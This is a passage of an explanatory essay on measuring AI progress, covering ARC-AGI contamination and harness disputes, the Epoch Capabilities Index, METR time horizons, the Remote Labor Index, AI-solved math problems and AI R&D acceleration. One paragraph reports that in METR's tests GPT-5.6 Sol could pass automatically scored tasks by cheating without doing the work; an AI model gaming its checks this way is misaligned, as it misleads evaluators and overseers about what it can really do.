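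The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, thinks this happened to the first two versions. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles will be really new to the model, even though it hasn't seen them. A high score is then weaker evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar problem, just as a good exam grade is weaker evidence when a student has worked through hundreds of past papers.

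The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI puzzles are coloured grids, which language models receive as grids of numbers. The model's reasoning used the colour names green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much the material raised the score, or whether Google included it on purpose.

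### A review of 445 benchmarks

Even without contamination, a test may measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues looked for signs of this in papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. From 46,114 papers, they picked 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

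| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers classed 47.8 percent of the definitions given in the papers as contested. The review's figures imply that about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37 percent had a contested one and 22 percent had none.

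The choice of questions can distort a score even if everyone accepts the definition. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers, which are harder for language models.

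The lack of statistics matters because many differences between models are small. If a model answers 70 percent of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. Another model may score 74 percent only because the choice of questions happened to favor it.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also gives benchmarks that nobody uses the same weight as those developers cite at each product launch, so it is better evidence about how researchers design benchmarks than about the few tests that dominate public claims.

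### Combining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. It adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The central formula is:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive over a limited range, with *D* as the middle of the range and α determining its width.

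Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Suppose a new model scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI. To find its capability, we solve

0.21 × (*C* − 145.4) = ln(0.72 / 0.28) ≈ 0.94,

which gives *C* ≈ 150. On WeirdML the model should then score σ(0.08 × 4.5), or about 59 percent.

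Suppose it actually scores 45 percent on WeirdML. That result alone would put its capability at about 143. No single value of *C* fits both scores, but the index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so it uses a compromise value.

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities. This works because the benchmarks used to test different models overlap. A model from 2022 and one from 2026 may have none in common, but models released in between can link them. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

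They acknowledge that the single-number assumption is false, but it works fairly well. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation. Some of its errors followed a pattern, with several of Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. The index also does well on a test like Regnault's for thermometers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But two indexes, like two thermometers, can agree and still share a fault. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism.

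An ECI value doesn't show how far a model is from AGI. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum, and Epoch AI set its units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. To mark AGI on the scale, someone would have to choose a test that an AGI must pass and estimate its difficulty, and people who define AGI differently would choose different tests.

Even the size of a gain depends on a choice of scale. We could replace every *C* and *D* with *C*\* = e^(*C*/10) and *D*\* = e^(*D*/10), and rewrite the formula as

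expected score = *C*\*^(10α) / (*C*\*^(10α) + *D*\*^(10α)).

This predicts the same scores on every benchmark. A rise from 130 to 140 is as large as a rise from 140 to 150 on the original scale, but on the new one the second rise is about 2.7 times as large. As with the mercury and alcohol thermometers, the order stays the same but the gaps change.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and found a smaller acceleration in a measure based on how long tasks take people. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals between ECI scores, like those between IQ scores, come from modelling assumptions. It also argues that the same artefact may affect both measures, because researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind. The agreement between the two measures is some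 evidence of a real change, but the figure of "almost twice" applies only to the ECI scale.

### The ARC-AGI series

MMLU's designers wanted to cover many subjects, while Chollet based his benchmark, ARC, on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill at a particular task is weak evidence of this kind of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It intends its tests to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that goal, and replaces them as AI systems catch up.

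For years, language models could hardly solve the first version's puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applying it to a new one. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that scores had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent within the test's computing limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

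ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that required more steps and took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. The winner of that year's competition scored 24 percent. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's first Grand Prize with 91.25 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), and three other teams passed the 85 percent threshold.

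ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. To make contamination harder, the foundation published only 25 games, kept 110 private and made the private games different from the public ones.

It describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation required that at least two of them complete every level on a first attempt. A typical person may do much worse. OpenAI estimated from play records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

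For each completed level, a system earns (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the number that a fairly efficient human player took. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it needs twice as many actions as the human on those levels, it scores 10 percent. A system that finishes all five levels but takes 1.58 times as many actions as the human on each also scores 40 percent, so the total alone doesn't show whether a system gets stuck or is merely slow.

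Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The table shows results with the foundation's standard setup and, where available, with the model developer's recommended settings.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
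| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

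OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning between moves. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again after every move. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. They pointed out that OpenAI's own products use these settings. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the 38.3 percent isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

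The foundation had good reasons for a bare setup. A harness can contain so much human advice about a test that the score mainly reflects the designer's intelligence. In one trial, with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at 0 percent on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more general contest system, which tests hypotheses about each game and keeps files of confirmed rules. The system scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model. Frieder credits many design and training choices together for the score, so it would be a mistake to credit the model alone.

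This objection is much weaker against OpenAI's settings, which aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use. He saw a "potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

Which score to use depends on what is being compared. People remember their own plans while they play, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison between a model and a person. The standard harness seems better for comparing models because it runs them all with the same software, but it handicaps some more than others. In December, Gemini 4 Argon trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points in the standard harness and by 2.5 points with adapters.

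Comparing scores from different harnesses is clearly a mistake. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports made it by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Constantin reports that ARC Prize has said it is not claiming AGI based on these results. That is consistent with its definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire, while the test covers only grid games. The test also measures efficiency only by counting actions, ignoring the computing between them. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in that set at launch. The human testers received about $20 per game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels,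 but someone who measures efficiency in money could still rank the human testers higher.

### When is it fair to replace a test?

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Critics often accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts by choosing a harder test whenever a machine passes the current one. The accusation deserves a serious answer because the foundation openly calls the remaining gap a moving target.

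Suppose a driving examiner always uses the same route, and a driving school teaches its pupils only that route. If the examiner finds out and changes the route, that corrects the test, because it is still about driving and the flaw would have mattered no matter who had passed. The examiner would be evading the result by telling the pupils who passed that real drivers can also repair an engine, since that is a different skill from driving.

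The foundation's record mostly looks like correction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described o3's result as a breakthrough and promised to keep the Grand Prize open until an efficient, open-source system reached 85 percent. The foundation didn't raise that threshold and paid the prize in 2026, although for the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, a year when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 reached only 24 percent, so the new test wasn't a response to AI systems beating the old one. It also made the test easier for AI systems by allowing provider adapters, and it published scores both with and without them.

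The weak point is the foundation's interpretation of its scores. After o3's success, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result was evidence of intelligence or of a flaw in the test. A defender of the series could reasonably reply that the puzzles test something necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. If so, the scores can't do what the foundation wants from its official leaderboard, which is to help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". An eye test can disqualify a pilot, but passing it doesn't show that someone can fly, or how close they are to being a pilot. In the same way, neither the early scores near 0 nor a score near 100 percent would show how far a model is from AGI.

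The series would reach a natural stopping point if designers could no longer find tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", which is how *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version. The gap that they set out to measure would then have closed. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The new version will continue the series if ordinary people can solve these tasks, but if only exceptional people can, the foundation will have changed the goal from matching human learning to something harder.

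Progress recorded on an old test still counts after the test is replaced. The best ARC-AGI score fell from 87.5 percent in December 2024 to 0.5 percent in March 2026 because the ARC Prize Foundation had changed the test, not because AI systems had become worse at puzzles. Researchers can keep the record continuous by running the same systems on both the old and new versions for a while, much as Epoch AI uses overlapping scores to link benchmarks.

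## What do tests of practical ability show about progress?

Under the capability-based account, an observer can judge progress without defining the goal. The observer asks what people can do with a field's products that they couldn't do before, and whether anyone needs it done. For example, doctors can disagree about what recovery from a spinal injury means but still agree that a patient who couldn't climb stairs in March can climb them in June.

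Unlike a benchmark score, practical work is useful in itself. If an AI system repairs a company's software, the company has working software, while a completed ARC-AGI grid is useful only as evidence of something else. But researchers usually have to estimate what a system can do from a sample of tasks, and a fixed sample with a scoring rule is a benchmark, so there is no sharp line between the two kinds of evidence. A test is closer to practice if people would pay for the work in it, or if its results are in units that mean something outside the test, such as hours of labour.

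### METR's time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths that a computer can score. The first version had 170, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another took about an hour, and one of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
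2. Time skilled people on them. The researchers used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. Have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and record how often each succeeds.
4. Fit a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

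The curve is logistic, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and β determines how fast the chance of success falls with each doubling of that length. When *t* equals *h*, the bracketed term is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent, so *h* is the system's 50 percent time horizon.

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued and applied to real work, within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

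A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often misread it as the time a system spends working. The system is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't equally likely to succeed or fail at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who runs it again after a failure will therefore often get another failure.

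### Twelve hours or seventy minutes?

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a system should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
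| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons differ by a factor of about 10, or 3.36 doublings. The function σ reaches 80 percent when its input is ln 4, or 1.39, so β must be 1.39 / 3.36, or about 0.41. The formula then gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length: 93 percent for ten minutes, 81 percent for an hour, 56 percent for eight hours and 33 percent for a 40-hour week. If the curve held at the extremes, the 99 percent horizon would be 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

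Which horizon matters depends on the consequences of a wrong result. A programmer who can check the work in five minutes may be happy to give the model a 12-hour job that it will fail half the time. If nobody will check the work, even a 70-minute job is too long unless one failure in five is acceptable.

The choice of reliability level can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's time horizon at 50 percent reliability, but a shorter one at 80 percent. The margins of error are large (5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50 percent), so the reversal may be noise. But anyone who accepts both levels can't rank these two models from the estimates. The early Mythos Preview leads at both levels, so they can still rank it first among the three.

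By November 2026 the figures had risen again. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These results come from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

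One difficulty is saturation. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the previous set took people 16 hours or more, and METR labelled any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Another difficulty is cheating, an example of Goodhart's law. A program scored the tasks, and the model could pass without doing the work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these figures robust.

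### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

METR's revision of its own task set is a good test of this objection. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revision cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Growth was very fast by either estimate, with horizons increasing almost fivefold a year at the first rate and almost sevenfold at the second.

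The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would be the same.

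A steady doubling time doesn't imply steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect the tasks more than the models. Hours of human labour are easier to understand than points on an index, but the gaps between systems still depend on the scale used.

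### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's, so a project doesn't need an answer that a computer can check.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026. Anthropic's table gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

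A newspaper could truthfully report both "Best AI still fails most freelance jobs" and "AI success at freelance work up sixteenfold in a year". The first headline describes the current success rate, which matters to a client deciding whether to hire a person this week. The second describes how fast that rate is rising, which matters more to a student deciding whether to train for the work. A sceptic who cites the low success rate therefore hasn't refuted someone who cites the rapid improvement, or vice versa.

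The success rate is also a poor basis for a forecast, because different ways of extending the trend give different results. Adding the same number of percentage points over the next year would give 80 percent. Multiplying by the same factor would give an impossible 682 percent. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by a factor of 27, and another rise by that factor would give a success rate of 95 percent.

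A stricter standard can make the same models appear to have made no progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result is useful to an employer who wants to replace a worker, but a pass mark that every model misses can't show whether the models are improving.

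### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can use a proof of an open problem even if they have no interest in AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

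AI Impacts' older study *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimated that about half of those still open are resolved in any 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would settle one of 100 open problems about every year and a half. The pace in late 2026 was roughly 90 times faster. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

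Ranking problems by mentions has an important advantage over company announcements, because it sets a fixed total against which to count successes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of those it tried. With a list of 100 problems, anyone can see that 68 remain. But mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is or how much depends on the answer.

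These results are strong evidence of ability in mathematics. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so contamination is much less of a worry than for benchmarks. The models also didn't rely mainly on counterexamples, which might take less insight than proofs. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade.

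OpenAI's ten mathematical results are weaker evidence of generality, because a system could be as lopsided in mathematics as Deep Blue was in chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI used a general-purpose system. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as calling it "our next major model". That counts in favour of breadth, but the evidence for breadth is the model's performance on other kinds of work, and more proofs would add little.

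### Clean tasks and messy work

Mathematics also has an unusually clear standard of success. The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* are an extreme case, chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed solution even though nobody knows one. Success is harder to judge in most work. For example, a manager may not find out for years whether a new product was a good idea.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. A plausible cause is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognise success easily and immediately.

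Several results support the claim of a gap. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues' project. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task.

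It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This doesn't quite contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because even the messy tasks were scored automatically. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant because people judge the results, and scores on it rose very fast in 2026. However, its projects still start with a client who knows what to ask for. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need repeated measurements of work that includes choosing the aim, and a test that every model fails can't yet provide them.

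Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related objection with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, he reports, horizons estimated by extending METR's results are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious reason not to treat a horizon as a description of everyday work. But part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. If a company measures tasks by the time its own experienced staff need, its horizons will be shorter by a similar factor even if the AI does equally well. Adjusting for this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold.

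### Ability and adoption

A system may be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption lags behind innovation by decades in safety-critical fields. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

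Adoption depends on hospitals and regulators, so it has no bearing on progress in AI if the question is what the technology could do. But the capability-based account appeals to what people need, and a patient needs a medicine that a doctor can prescribe. An observer should report ability and adoption separately, because they can change independently. Even when both change a lot, the known change in results can be much smaller. Narayanan notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

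### Can faster AI research serve as a yardstick?

AI companies want AI to speed up their own research, so some observers treat that speed-up as a measure of progress that requires no definition of AGI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy also uses this speed-up as a formal threshold, with a provision for when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause.

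In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated how much AI R&D had accelerated at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

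An estimate of a speed-up also depends on how progress is measured, so it is not an independent yardstick. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index. The 1.9-fold figure therefore depends on how the index spaces its points, as with Epoch AI's index, and on the line analysts fit to the scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found another pattern that fits the public data well: a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

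An experiment with a fixed task avoids the problem of scale. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Measuring progress in hours doesn't require agreement on what AGI is, but this task represents only part of a research programme. If work of this kind takes up 40 percent of a project and the rest goes no faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/1.8), or only about 1.2.

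Google DeepMind's statements show how hard it is for outsiders to apply this yardstick. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

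The two statements could both be true. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points every year. Last year its researchers achieved that alone. This year the remaining problems are harder, so the researchers' work adds only 6 points, and AI's help adds the other 4. AI is then a major factor in the gains, even though progress hasn't sped up. The company's work may also have changed in the weeks between the statements, or one of the statements may have been wrong. To decide between these explanations, an observer would have to know how fast Google DeepMind would have advanced without AI, and they can't work that out from the index or the share of code that AI writes.

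## What can a theory of the goal add?

Image classifiers are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than a cow on a beach. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this finding to show how a system can score well without learning what its designers intended. If most of the test photographs show pastures, the score will not reveal the problem. Someone who knew that the network relied on the grass could predict the failure without testing it on photographs of beaches.

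On the theory-based account, explanations and predictions like these count as progress, as do better grounds for deciding which questions matter. A theory might help with a contested goal by giving it an exact definition. It might also show how far current methods can go, which observers can't work out from scores or successful products.

### Before a field has a paradigm

Kuhn calls a field "pre-paradigmatic" when its members don't yet share theories, methods and standards for good work. One of his examples is electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters treated attraction and friction as basic, others thought repulsion was just as basic, and others treated electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group could explain its favourite effects but had trouble with the rest, and authors had to defend their basic assumptions in every book. Most researchers came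 to accept Benjamin Franklin's theory after it explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. They could then take the basics for granted and work on detailed questions.

Kuhn thought that before this point, progress is hard to find except within each school. Parts of AI research still look like this. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers who explain neural networks by finding "circuits" in them have no clear account of what a circuit is.

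A field can have a paradigm and still disagree about its goal. Most AI researchers train large neural networks and compare them on the same tests, yet they disagree about what AGI is. Nguyen describes the rival notions of intelligence as lenses that emphasise different kinds of performance, and denies that they form the "hard core" of a single research programme.

### Lakatos's test

That phrase comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who proposed around 1970 that we should judge a series of theories as a whole. Members of a research programme refuse to give up its hard core of assumptions, and when a prediction fails they change another assumption instead. Every programme needs such repairs. It is progressive if the repairs lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if researchers only adjust it to fit facts they already know.

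Astronomers made both kinds of repair to Newton's theory of gravitation. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position.

Mercury's orbit also turned slightly too fast, by 43 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but this time nobody found one. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the number to fit Mercury, so Mercury's orbit was no evidence for it. The same number implied that the Moon's orbit should turn about 140 extra seconds of arc per century, which calculations in the early 1900s ruled out. Einstein's general relativity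 gave the right figure for Mercury in 1915 without an adjustable number. It also predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed in 1919.

Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus, and later another to explain the orbit of Mercury. The proposals had the same form, so astronomers had to look for the planets to learn that the first was right and the second wrong. Lakatos's test relies on such observations, which makes it useful when a goal is contested, because people who disagree about the goal can still agree on whether a prediction came true. However, the test shows whether researchers are learning about their subject, not how close they are to the goal. Lakatos also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, since it may recover, so the test is more conclusive for past research than for current research.

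### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to define the goal of AI research mathematically is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, concluded that most of them concern the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turned this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

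- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
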